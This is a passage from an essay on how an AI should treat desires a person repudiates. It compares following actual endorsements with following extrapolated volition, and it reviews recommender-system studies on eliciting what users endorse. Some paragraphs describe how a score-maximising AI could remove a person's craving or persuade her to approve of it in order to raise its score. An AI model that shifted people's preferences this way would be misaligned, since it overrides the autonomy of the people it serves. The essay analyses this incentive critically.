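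These rules set how much weight an AI should give a repudiated desire when it compares ways of satisfying people. They don't specify what the AI may do about the desire itself. It might decline to satisfy Dana's craving, block her from acting on it, offer her treatment, or remove the craving. Each requires a different kind of permission from her.

*Not feeding the desire* requires the least. The AI's only reason to fetch the drug was that Dana wanted it, and her repudiation of that desire undercuts the reason. Dana remains free to get the drug elsewhere, unless the AI controls every source of it, as an AI that had taken over the world might. In that case, refusing to supply her would amount to blocking her.

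*Blocking action* requires Dana's permission as well as her disapproval of the craving. If she gives the AI the key to the cabinet and tells it not to return the key before Monday, whatever she says, she has authorised it to block her in that way until then. If she has only said that she hates the craving, she has not authorised this. The calculation behind the table does not capture this difference, because it treats her wish not to be interfered with as 4 points that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. Adding more points for interference would not solve the problem. Locking the cabinet is hardly interference once Dana has handed over the key, and until she does, a high score for keeping her job does not amount to her consent.

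*Offering treatment* leaves the decision with Dana and also scores well. Suppose she would accept the treatment and it would work in time to save her job. She would go without the drug but keep the job and be left alone, for a score of 5(1 + λ) + 4. This is always 4 points higher than locking the drug away, and it is higher than supplying the drug when λ exceeds about 0.23. Much of the difficulty in the original case came from allowing the AI only two options. Armstrong similarly argues that a person's preferences are rarely so opposed that no compromise exists. If Dana declined the treatment, however, the AI would again have only the original two options.

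Anthropic's guidance for Claude supports the same conclusion. It lists "enabling unhealthy patterns" among the things people often see as corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing among those they see as disrespectful. It also tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives, while allowing it to voice concerns. Together, these count against both readily supplying Dana and locking the cabinet on her, but leave room for an offer she can decline.

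*Removing the desire* goes furthest, and a rule that maximises scores can strongly favour it. With λ at 1, locking the drug away scores 10. If the AI removed Dana's craving, it could then leave her alone and she would keep her job, for a score of 14. The extra 4 points are for leaving her alone, but she would keep her job when left alone only because the AI had changed her. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe the same incentive in existing technology, where a system trained to do well over a long period has an incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. They propose penalising a system for moving preferences outside a range of "safe" shifts, which might be those that would have happened without it.

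Dana wants to lose her craving, but removing it might not give her what she wants. Ashton and Franklin (2022) show why in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. People can wish they were different without wanting to change. Someone may enjoy a film as a "guilty pleasure", wishing they didn't, and still not want to stop enjoying such films in future. People who do want to change also have preferences about what brings the change about. One of them dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them, so as not to miss out on the cooking. That person would presumably welcome a good mushroom risotto, but might not welcome someone altering their brain while they slept.

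"I want not to crave" doesn't specify how the craving should be removed. Counselling might remove it, and so might a medicine that made the drug sickening, or surgery that dulled her other pleasures as well. Dana might now welcome one of these and be horrified by another. Armstrong gives the example of a bacon eater who wants to be slim. Liposuction would make them slim while they went on eating bacon, but they may not want it and may never have thought about it. Armstrong adds that their opinion could depend on how the AI described it. They might reject it if the description began with "lazy people can cheat by" and accept it if it began with "efficient people can optimise by". An AI could similarly get the answer it was looking for from Dana by choosing how to describe a treatment.

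Franklin and colleagues call these attitudes to the process "preference-change preferences". They argue that a change can give someone exactly the preferences they wanted and still be wrong because of how it happened. They cite the view that subliminal methods interfere with people's autonomy, since people cannot properly understand why they have a preference if they were unaware of what produced it. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character avoid this problem. On this view, an AI that quietly removed Dana's craving overnight would wrong her even if she woke up relieved.

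A policy of never removing desires would also fail her. Ashton and Franklin point out that a system that stops people from changing in ways they want to change may trap them with preferences they would rather not have. They suggest that if a recommender can predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it should tell the user beforehand and ask whether they are comfortable with the change, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The AI would have to explain to Dana how a treatment would affect her craving and anything else she cares about, and whether she could reverse it, and then wait for her answer.

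Ashton and Franklin concede that asking first might not be enough, because a system could change what people think of their own preferences and then act with their approval. The weighting rule would reward this if the AI applied it to whatever attitudes Dana ended up with. With λ at 1 and only the original two options, the AI's best score is 10, for locking the drug away. If it persuaded Dana to be glad of her craving, it could supply the drug and score 20.

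## Whether actual endorsements leave the AI less to judge

An AI that followed Dana's extrapolated volition would have to decide which improved version of Dana to consult. The main argument for going by her endorsements instead is that the AI never has to make that choice. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that follows a person's extrapolated volition must choose an idealization, which means deciding what improvements to imagine in the person and how far to take them.
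2. The facts about the person and the world do not settle that choice.
3. The person's endorsements are facts about the person as they are now.
4. An AI that follows endorsements therefore has one judgement fewer to make.

A judgement here is a choice the AI must make that the person's own attitudes do not settle. Finding out what Dana endorses may be hard, but that is a question about her, which she may be able to answer. The conclusion is only that the AI avoids choosing an idealization. It may still have to choose other things, such as the value of λ.

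### Why extrapolation requires a choice

Yudkowsky accepts the first premise. He uses the word "dynamic" for any procedure that turns facts about a person into an account of their volition, and he warns that the label doesn't guarantee a sensible procedure, since someone could apply it to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Programmers have to choose the first dynamic. Yudkowsky hopes that it could then work out a better one that people would want, but he allows that different starting points might lead to different results, each best by its own criterion.

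Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* shows how many smaller choices extrapolation involves. It describes three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge and, to some degree, self-control. Increasing self-control requires deciding which parts of a person should control the others. Considering more arguments requires deciding which ones are valid, because some things, such as a pattern of spinning pixels that hacks the brain, change people's minds without giving them any reason to. Arbital would separate valid arguments from such influences by conditions that people would endorse, so extrapolation already relies on a kind of endorsement here.

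The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest case for the second premise in 2021. He examined the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. He had long found this view attractive but came to doubt that it could supply a single authoritative standard.

Carlsmith compares people with a robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a slot in its code. Anyone could make this robot smarter and then check that the slot still held the same goal. Humans have no such slot. Their beliefs, feelings and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealization is supposed to turn them into a coherent set of values. On this view, the idealization procedure determines what a person's values are, so we can't test it by asking whether it preserved them.

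The most popular procedure is to give the person full information. Carlsmith thinks that a being with full information would be more like a god than a well-read human. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. The present Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies. The being cannot explain to him why its world is appealing, but tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced this being, but that doesn't help decide whether the process would improve his values or replace them.

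The order in which people learn things may also matter. Suppose a fully informed Dana must know how the drug feels at its best and what twenty years of dependence do to a person's friendships. She might see the high as bait if she learned about the friendships first, but as worth losing friends for if she learned about the high first. Both versions of Dana would know everything, and her present attitudes don't determine which one an AI should consult, so the AI would have to choose.

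Information also doesn't settle conflicts between the things a person wants for their own sake. Carlsmith takes this point from David Hume's division between facts and values. If you can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts you know now, you can't work it out from the rest of the facts either. Even if Dana knew everything about her craving, she might still have it and still wish she didn't.

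Sometimes it is unclear whether an influence counts as information. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. An idealized version of him that has read the novel is an egoist who thinks it was a revelation, while one that hasn't is still an altruist who thinks it is a form of brainwashing.

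These arguments do not show that the choice of idealization always matters. Carlsmith accepts that many procedures might give the same answer to many questions, since hardly any plausible version of him would devote himself to eating bricks or torturing cats. An AI could rule out such pursuits for Dana without choosing among her idealized selves. The second premise is better supported for questions on which those selves could easily differ, and whether Dana would be better off without her craving may be one of them.

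### Whether there is any reason to idealize

Subjectivists hold that what is good for a person depends on that person's own attitudes, but most of them count only the attitudes the person would have if better informed. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies this change.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, checking would be pointless, since any reading would be correct. Similarly, if Dana's attitudes make things good for her, there seems to be no independent answer that better-informed attitudes could track more reliably. Enoch concluded that subjectivists face a dilemma. Actual desires fit the spirit of their view but give implausible results. Idealized desires give better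 results, but the natural reason for preferring them assumes that value does not depend on desire. He made an exception for subjectivists who openly set out to revise our ordinary ideas about value.

An AI that cares for people on their own terms treats their attitudes much as a subjectivist does. If Enoch is right, the AI would have no way to choose between idealizations and no reason to use one.

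Sobel replies that subjectivists idealize to give people an accurate picture of what they are choosing. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil the same flavour in every trial. They can design the test this way without any view about which flavour should win. In another example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Sobel says that a desire formed with an accurate picture is more truly a desire for its object, and that a subjectivist can give it more authority for that reason.

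This is a good answer to the question of why anyone should idealize. It also partly answers the question of how, because it supports giving Dana an accurate idea of her options but gives no reason to make her calmer or kinder. To that extent it weakens the second premise. But the testers can vary the order of the flavours and let the palate recover, and nobody can do that with twenty years of dependence. Sobel himself argued in 1994 that it is hard to see how one person could have an accurate picture of every option. For instance, someone who has had many first kisses could not experience another as a person who had never kissed anybody would. Other defenders of idealization disagree about the form it should take. Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivism itself requires idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

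Enoch's challenge also applies to endorsements. Robert Noggle proposed counting only the desires a person identifies with more strongly, and Enoch asked why those should count and the others not. The answer can't be that they are actual desires, because the others are too. Enoch thinks a subjectivist who does not idealize should by default count every desire a person has, endorsed or not. He repeated the general point in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, observing that philosophers who base norms on our responses rarely count all of our actual responses.

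Sobel thinks Enoch's default defeats its own purpose. Tying a person's good to their desires was meant to avoid an account of it that they would find alien, but people find some of their actual desires alien, as Dana does her craving. They seldom feel this way about what they would want if they knew more. For example, hardly any traveller would refuse to ask local people about restaurants for fear that the resulting desires would not be their own. Sobel's reply therefore supports preferring Dana's endorsements to her present wants, but it also supports correcting those endorsements when she is misinformed.

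### When an endorsement rests on a mistake

The third premise is true, but facts about a person include their mistaken beliefs. If Dana's repudiation rests on a false belief about her liver, an AI that can talk to her can correct it. But suppose she is unconscious after an accident, and the hospital has one chance to give her a treatment that would permanently end the craving. The AI can either follow her actual repudiation, and so base the decision on a mistake, or work out what she would think without the mistake, and so begin to extrapolate.

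It would help to have a point at which to stop. Yudkowsky offers three measures that could mark one, although he calls them ad hoc:

- *Distance* is the gap between a person and their extrapolated volition. Between the short distance at which they would readily agree and the long one at which they would be baffled, there is a medium distance that takes long education and argument to cross.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. An AI might be able to say only that you have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
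- *Muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict themselves. You might not want the banana if you got it, and complain that you wanted it if you didn't.

An AI could then correct an endorsement only when all three are low. In the hospital, it could set Dana's repudiation aside if she would accept the result of a liver scan at once and would almost certainly stop minding the craving. It could not do so if she were just as likely to go on hating the craving for what it does to her mornings, because the spread would be too great. It also could not do so if she would stop minding only after years of studying the philosophy of pleasure. If she would resent both losing the craving and keeping it, her attitude would be muddled, and the AI would have no corrected version to follow.

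*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that extrapolated volition treats people's inconsistencies as errors or noise to filter out. That is a fair description of the ideal, but Yudkowsky's measure of muddle limits its practical effect, because he wanted an AI to exert less influence where people's wishes were muddled. If the confusion grew too great, he thought a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess.

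Yudkowsky also thought that distance and spread should weaken a positive instruction faster than a warning. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Similarly, if some improved versions of Dana would miss her craving, the AI would have a reason to look for a reversible treatment, though not to encourage the craving. Yudkowsky devised these rules for an AI acting for all humanity, and later in the same essay he doubted that they belonged in the AI's initial design.

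The three measures leave the AI with less to decide, but it still has to use some judgment. Yudkowsky gives no figure for how much spread is too much. The AI must also predict whether Dana "would readily agree" to a correction, so even the smallest correction is a short-distance extrapolation. An AI that made such corrections would differ from one that followed her extrapolated volition mainly in how far it extrapolated.

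Telling Dana the truth when she is awake avoids this problem because her answer is an actual attitude. But the AI still has to choose which facts to mention and in what order. If the order of learning can change what a fully informed person values, it can presumably also affect what Dana thinks after an afternoon's conversation.

### Whether an endorsement can be wrong

Some endorsements seem mistaken even though no simple fact would correct them. Tobias grew up in a religious community that regards secular music as corrupting. He loves playing dance tunes on the violin but sincerely wishes he did not. An AI following his endorsements would treat his love of the music as a problem to help him with.

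Carlsmith sees a general difficulty for views that rely on actual attitudes. If someone's current attitudes set the standard for everything else they want, no standard remains for judging those attitudes. He was writing about people's preferences over how to idealize themselves, but the objection applies equally to endorsements. If endorsements set the standard, Tobias's repudiation counts against his love of the violin, but not the reverse.

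People do not usually reason like this. In Carlsmith's example, someone favours a method of reflection, discovers that it would lead them to give up something they cherish, and may then turn against the method. Tobias could likewise take the prospect of losing the violin as a reason to question what his community taught him. Carlsmith adds that some people would choose methods that ended inquiry early and left them permanently deceived.

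Using idealized attitudes does not solve the problem neatly either. If the right idealization is the one you would choose after being idealized, the definition is circular. Requiring that the person a process produces approve of it is too weak a test. Carlsmith points out that someone could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips and into regarding the brainwashing as enlightenment.

A defender of endorsements can answer that the AI should follow Tobias's attitudes as they change. If he leaves the community at thirty and is glad of his music, the AI will help him play. On this view, his repudiation is beyond challenge only while he holds it. This answer works if the AI has left him able to change his mind. But if it removed his love of the violin at twenty, it may also have removed what would have made him doubt the repudiation.

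Kanwal and Tran propose a check called "reflective endorsement", made at the end of a period. An AI's policy passes if the person's dissatisfaction with how things went, judged by the preferences they have then, stays below a set tolerance. This would catch the harm if Tobias left the community and missed his music. It might not catch the harm if he no longer cared about music, because the AI would have changed the preferences used to judge it. Somebody also has to choose the tolerance and the end date.

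An AI could try to avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later selves by acting only when the result would be at least as good as doing nothing by every self's standards. Kanwal and Tran discuss a formal criterion of this kind and expect that an AI following it would often do nothing. They conclude that alignment is underdetermined without assumptions about which of a person's changing preferences should count. Following actual endorsements still requires such assumptions, because each endorsement is a person's attitude at a particular time.

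### Endorsements within extrapolated volition

The argument also treats endorsement and extrapolation as rivals, although extrapolated volition already includes people's wishes about what kind of people to be. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Fred, who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says he wants to stop Steve from hurting others, but an AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing. He also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and this hope would deepen over the years even after he learned that such beings are a myth. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at having wanted to kill.

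Yudkowsky says he would not help with a murder in any case. He asks whether killing Steve would count as helping Fred if Fred is the only person considered. He concludes that it would not, because Fred's volition does not include the murder, and he classifies this as a medium-distance extrapolation.

Fred's endorsements alone do not give such a clear result. He repudiates hatred, but he does not know that it motivates his plan, and he may well approve of wanting to protect people from Steve. An AI that took his attitudes uncorrected would count the desire to kill as endorsed. To reach the better answer, it would have to correct his belief about his own motives, then apply his wish to be free of hatred to a desire he has never connected with it. Arbital describes a milder case, in which someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is goodwill. They would change their mind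 if they saw a printout of their emotions, which would show considerable bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

Fred's extrapolation depends heavily on his actual wish not to hate. Yudkowsky also wants an AI to extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated". He takes this to mean that it should ask whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before asking what that volition favours. An AI following endorsements would stop at what Fred now thinks of his desires, while one following his extrapolated volition would also predict how his wish to be a better person would grow. The drawback of this further step is that, as Yudkowsky admits, uncertainty about what kind of person Fred wants to be could affect hundreds or millions of other predictions about him.

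Franklin and colleagues go further and argue that every idealization expresses a meta-preference. Theorists often say that people's true preferences are the ones they would have with full information, rational reflection, plenty of time and no pressure. Each of these conditions reflects a preference about which states of mind to trust. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they might reasonably reject a calm, studious version of themselves to represent them. Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones.

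This supports the second premise if only the theorist prefers calm reflection. But if the person has a view about which state of mind to trust, that view can settle the choice, so the AI need not make it. Sobel mentions a theory of this kind, by Connie Rosati, based on the desires we would have under conditions that we ourselves find authoritative, at least when we are sober and aware. Suppose Dana says, "Go by what I think when I'm sober." An AI that followed this instruction while she was high would be idealizing because of an actual attitude of hers, so in her case the two approaches would no longer be alternatives.

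Few people have worked out such instructions in detail, and those who have may contradict themselves. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) argues that appealing to meta-preferences doesn't resolve conflicts between values, because meta-preferences are values too and conflict in the same way. Appealing to further preferences about those either ends in an arbitrary choice or never ends. The problem may be less severe for one person. Dana's instruction about sobriety is enough for tonight's decision if nothing else she thinks conflicts with it. But the AI couldn't use it to decide whether to trust a sober Dana who had also spent ten years in a monastery.

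### Which judgements the AI still has to make

| Judgement | What happens if the AI follows endorsements |
|---|---|
| Which greatly improved version of the person to consult | Removed |
| Which false beliefs to correct | Kept |
| How the person would respond to a simple correction | Kept when the AI cannot ask them |
| Whether to go by the person's earlier or later attitudes | Kept |
| How to weigh a desire against the person's attitude to it | Moved from an idealized person's reflection to a rule with a number such as λ |
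| Which facts and arguments to present, and in what order | Moved from a simulation to a real conversation |
| Whether an endorsement is a mistake | Moved to the person, provided they can still change their mind |

The argument from actuality therefore shows only that relying on actual endorsements spares the AI one judgement, and only when it can stop at small corrections. That judgement is important, because an AI that deferred to the wrong idealized selves could commit people to a future they were unable to understand or criticise. Dana cannot check the reasoning of a version of herself who has considered every argument, but she can complain that the AI left out a fact, object to the weight it gave her craving, or say that she was high when she answered its question. Following her endorsements may not leave the AI with fewer judgements overall, but it makes more of them open to her correction.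 Most of this advantage is lost in the hospital, where the AI cannot ask her anything.

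## How well a person's endorsements can be found out

An AI that followed Dana's endorsements would first have to learn what she thinks of her craving. It could watch what she does, see whether she accepts offers to restrict herself, or ask her. Researchers have tried all three, often with people using phones and social media, where companies have a commercial reason to learn what users want and plenty of behaviour to study.

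### Watching what people do

Brown uses an example to show why the behaviour that recommender systems record reveals so little about what people endorse. Someone scrolling through a feed skips one video, x, and then watches another, y, for twelve seconds. The system will probably show this person more videos like y. Brown lists six things that might have happened:

- They enjoy videos like y and want more of them.
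- The video caught their eye, and they have no preference between the two kinds.
- It caught their eye, but they think such videos waste their time and would rather see ones like x.
- It caught their eye, but they think both kinds waste their time and would rather see a third kind.
- They weren't watching at all, because their spouse had started talking to them.
- They watched it because they hated it, and they want no more of the kind.

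Only the third and fourth cases come close to repudiation, and even there the person may be judging the videos and not their own taste for them. In the fifth case the person has no desire to watch y, so there is nothing to endorse or repudiate. The system would therefore have to work out whether the person wanted to watch y before considering whether they endorsed wanting to. Brown adds that a few seconds of viewing hardly counts as a decision, and credits the general point to Amartya Sen. Someone watching a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

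The argument works well against a single signal, such as twelve seconds of viewing, but is weaker against a longer record, because people who dislike one of their desires often do something about it. Armstrong's bacon eater takes precautions against eating bacon. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that looks for evidence of this kind. If a user watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the extension offers to create a preference for avoiding video games. The user decides whether to accept, which is sensible because they may have disliked only that clip.

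Companies' own measurements suggest that the routine signals are weak. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules of thumb implied that a video matched someone's interests, the person agreed 48.3 percent of the time. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared behaviour on a large platform with users' answers about whether they would come back for similar posts. Likes, shares and the other usual signals were very weakly related to those answers.

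A feed built on such signals can also give people things they say they don't want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The second set served as a baseline, since people might see angry posts because they choose to follow angry accounts. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

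The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose for them. Milli and colleagues then assembled a third timeline from the tweets each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but may also have contained more posts that agreed with the reader's politics. Some of those readers might wish they were more willing to hear the other side, and asking which tweets they want to see would not have revealed this.

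### Offers of self-restriction

People sometimes choose to limit their own future options, and such a choice seems to be better evidence than a click that they repudiate a desire. Someone who cared only about satisfying her strongest desire at each moment would have no reason to make her later desires harder to satisfy.

Brown cites an experiment of this kind, *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. They let participants set limits on their own smartphone use that were difficult to override, without any reward for doing so. Seventy-eight percent of participants set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. The economists concluded that people use more digital media than they would have chosen in advance.

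Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman had earlier tried an offer with higher stakes, reported in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). They offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account in which to deposit money for six months. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. About 11 percent accepted. After six months, smokers who had been offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who had not.

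Setting a phone limit was free, whereas a smoker who opened the account could lose their savings, so these figures don't show that phone users repudiate their habits seven times as often as smokers do. A smoker who hated their craving but expected to give in to it would have had good reason to refuse the account. An AI should not treat Dana's refusal of a similar contract as a sign that she is content with her craving.

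Acceptance is also ambiguous. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), by Mariana Carrera and colleagues, describes an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 participants. The researchers offered some contracts that committed people to going to the gym more and others that committed them to going less. About half of the people who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. Few people can have a settled wish to be committed to both. Some probably misjudged what a contract was worth to them, and some may have felt they ought to take a contract because researchers were offering it.

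Whether people accepted a contract also had little to do with how far their behaviour departed from their plans. When the researchers made people more aware of such departures, demand for the contracts fell, possibly because people who expect to fail are wary of penalties. If so, those who see their own weakness most clearly might be the least likely to sign.

Even careful and sincere acceptance may come from prudence alone, like that of the smoker who objects to his craving only because of the cancer risk. A student may limit her phone use in May because she has exams in June, without minding that she enjoys her phone.

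Commitments are better evidence of what people permit, as when Dana hands over the key to the cabinet. An AI could also use the check from the gym experiment. Suppose Dana agrees when the AI offers to lock the drug away, but agrees just as readily on another day when it offers to keep the cabinet open at all times. Her answers would show that she tends to say yes to offers, and the AI would need to ask her more carefully.

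### Asking people directly

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck came closer to asking for endorsements in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked laboratory participants which rules they wanted their own decisions to follow, and gave them a financial reason to answer seriously. The rules were standard principles of rational choice, such as the principle that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had said they wanted to follow, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow the rules and changed their choices to fit them.

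Someone who had seen only the first round of choices would have concluded that these people did not care about the rules. An AI could use the same procedure with Dana by asking what she wants to be moved by, noting when she acts otherwise, and showing her the conflict. But the result would be harder to interpret. People who break a rule about lotteries usually have no urge to break it, so they can fix the mistake as soon as they see it. Dana may see the conflict and take the drug anyway, even though she rejects her craving as much as before.

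Companies ask far more people simpler questions. Meta asks a random sample of Facebook Reels users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests, and trains a model to predict the answers for other videos. The model raised precision from 48.3 to 63.2 percent and accuracy from 59.5 to 71.5 percent. It also found 66.1 percent of the videos that matched people's interests, up from 45.4 percent. In tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.84 percent.

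Total engagement rose too, by 5.2 percent. If many users had used the survey to object to their own compulsive viewing, we might have expected them to watch less once Meta acted on their answers. The rise suggests that the survey mostly measures what people like, and leaves open whether they are glad that they like it.

When an AI asks someone what they want, the answer depends partly on which question it asks. Bakhshi and colleagues ran three surveys across 18 countries, each with between about 59,000 and 76,000 responses. They asked users whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, or how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers about returning correlated at 0.58 with answers about interests and at 0.63 with answers about worth, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers consider this a good result because it shows that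 the questions are related but not redundant.

Suppose Mira watches celebrity gossip for an hour every night, looks forward to it all day, and wishes she didn't care about it. She might answer as follows:

| Question | Asked by | Mira's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this video match your interests? | Meta; Bakhshi and colleagues | A great deal |
| Will you return for more posts like this? | Bakhshi and colleagues | Very likely |
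| Was this video worth your time? | Bakhshi and colleagues | Barely |
| Do you want to see posts like this here? | Milli and colleagues | Yes in the evening, no the next morning |
| Are you glad that you want to watch these videos? | None of them | No |

Of the three questions that Bakhshi and colleagues compared, only the one about returning helped them predict who would use the platform the next day, raising accuracy from 78 to 83 percent. But someone with a compulsion she hates would honestly answer "very likely" to that question. An AI that chose its questions by how well they predicted behaviour would tend to choose ones that hide the fact that people reject the desires they act on.

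*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) makes a similar choice for video platforms. It distinguishes questionnaires about interests, which measure long-term tastes, from questionnaires about values, which measure underlying attitudes. It argues for a third kind, which asks users whether they are satisfied with the video they are watching, because the answers reflect their immediate experience. That may suit a company that wants people to enjoy each video, but Mira would probably say she was satisfied, since she enjoys the gossip while it lasts.

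People may also give answers that make them look good. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this problem by asking each of 20 participants to build a news feed for an imaginary person instead of themselves. The participants were Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with poor material. Their feeds drew on more reliable sources than a feed designed for engagement, and they also found them more satisfying.

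The study cannot show how common such gaps are, because the researchers excluded the four people who did not have one. Participants also chose for an imaginary person, which is different from choosing for themselves. They considered that person's social circumstances and what ought to be visible in a shared space. Someone can think other people should read serious news and still be content with their own taste for gossip.

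### Language models as interviewers

Surveys use fixed questions, but a language model can ask follow-up questions and read what people write in their own words. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people say what they want from a feed. They suspected that people leave out important details because they picture the posts they hope for and forget the ones that could spoil the feed.

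All 400 participants first wrote a description of a feed they would like. The researchers then randomly assigned them one of two ways to try again. Some answered interview questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then the kinds of post they would find useful or annoying. The others received similar advice in writing and produced a new description by themselves. Each participant then compared feeds built from their first and second attempts, without knowing which came first.

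Of the people who were interviewed, 48 percent preferred the second feed, 29 percent preferred the first, and 23 percent had no preference. Of those who received only written advice, 33 percent preferred the second feed and 28 percent the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Interviewed people liked 56 percent of the posts in their second feed, up from 50 percent in their first, and disliked 22 percent, down from 28 percent.

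The gains are modest, and nearly three in ten people preferred the feed they had described without help. Some found the interview version repetitive. In other cases, a long list of secondary wishes crowded out the main one, so a person who had asked for Star Wars posts got fewer of them. An AI that interviewed Dana at length could make the same mistake by giving a passing remark about her sleep as much weight as her hatred of the craving.

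The interview also seems to have changed the participants. They rated even their original feeds lower than the other group rated theirs, and Popowski and colleagues suggest that having to say exactly what they wanted had made them more demanding. An interviewer may therefore help create some of the attitudes it records.

People can also state their values as numbers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed in which users give each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and wealth, a weight from −1 to 1. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The system multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results to score the post. A post that the model rates 6 for caring and 0 for everything else scores 6 for a user who gives caring a weight of 1 and −6 for a user who gives it −1.

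The model rated posts about as well as people do. On 4,562 posts that human annotators had already rated, its ratings differed from the consensus by 0.95 points on average, while a single annotator's differed from the others' by 1.07. But this only measures how well the model rates posts, and the system relies on users to describe themselves. The paper acknowledges that what people want to see may not match their personal values. For example, someone who values humility may not want to read about it regularly.

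Language models can also describe people's habits accurately. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), researchers grouped the videos that thousands of Americans had recently watched, and a language model named the interest behind each group. More than 80 percent of the people surveyed said the name fitted the videos very or extremely closely, and 71 percent expressed strong interest in seeing more such videos. So the model could identify what people had been watching even when they were not keen to watch more of it. The researchers did not ask people whether they approved of the interest.

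Barua and colleagues made the most direct attempt to learn what people want on reflection. They define "reflective preferences" as those that emerge when people consider their goals, their values and how they want to spend their attention. Their browser extension uses short notifications to ask users about these preferences while they browse. It then adjusts their YouTube feed by hiding some videos, inserting others, and simulating viewing so that YouTube's algorithm recommends different ones.

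Eight people used the full version for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Seven others used a version that let them enter preferences on a separate page but did not prompt them. In the full version, 49.3 percent of videos matched something the user had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3 percent in the other. Users of the full version revised their preferences 11.5 times on average. The other seven made one revision in total, and one of them forgot that the system existed. With so few participants the figures are only suggestive, and part of the difference arose because the full version adjusted the feed much more often. But they indicate that an AI would miss a great deal if it waited for people to volunteer their preferences.

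Two other results matter more for endorsement. First, users could tell the extension to avoid certain content, which was the closest it came to recording a repudiation. The two versions showed no significant difference on this measure, but both hid such content automatically, so this may only mean the simple version was already good enough. Second, the extension was meant to encourage reflection, but people mostly used it to name topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants. They seldom mentioned compulsive use or the pace of their viewing. Barua and colleagues think prompts shown during a video draw people's attention to whatever is on the screen.

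Barua and colleagues also tested how well software could match videos to the preferences people had written, using 408 pairs that participants had labelled themselves. They scored each method from 0 to 1, penalising both missed and false matches. A method that used the person's own name for a preference scored 0.76, but the score fell to 0.68 when a language model first expanded that name into a list of related topics. The researchers still kept the expanded lists, because users could read and correct them.

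### What a better reader would still have to interpret

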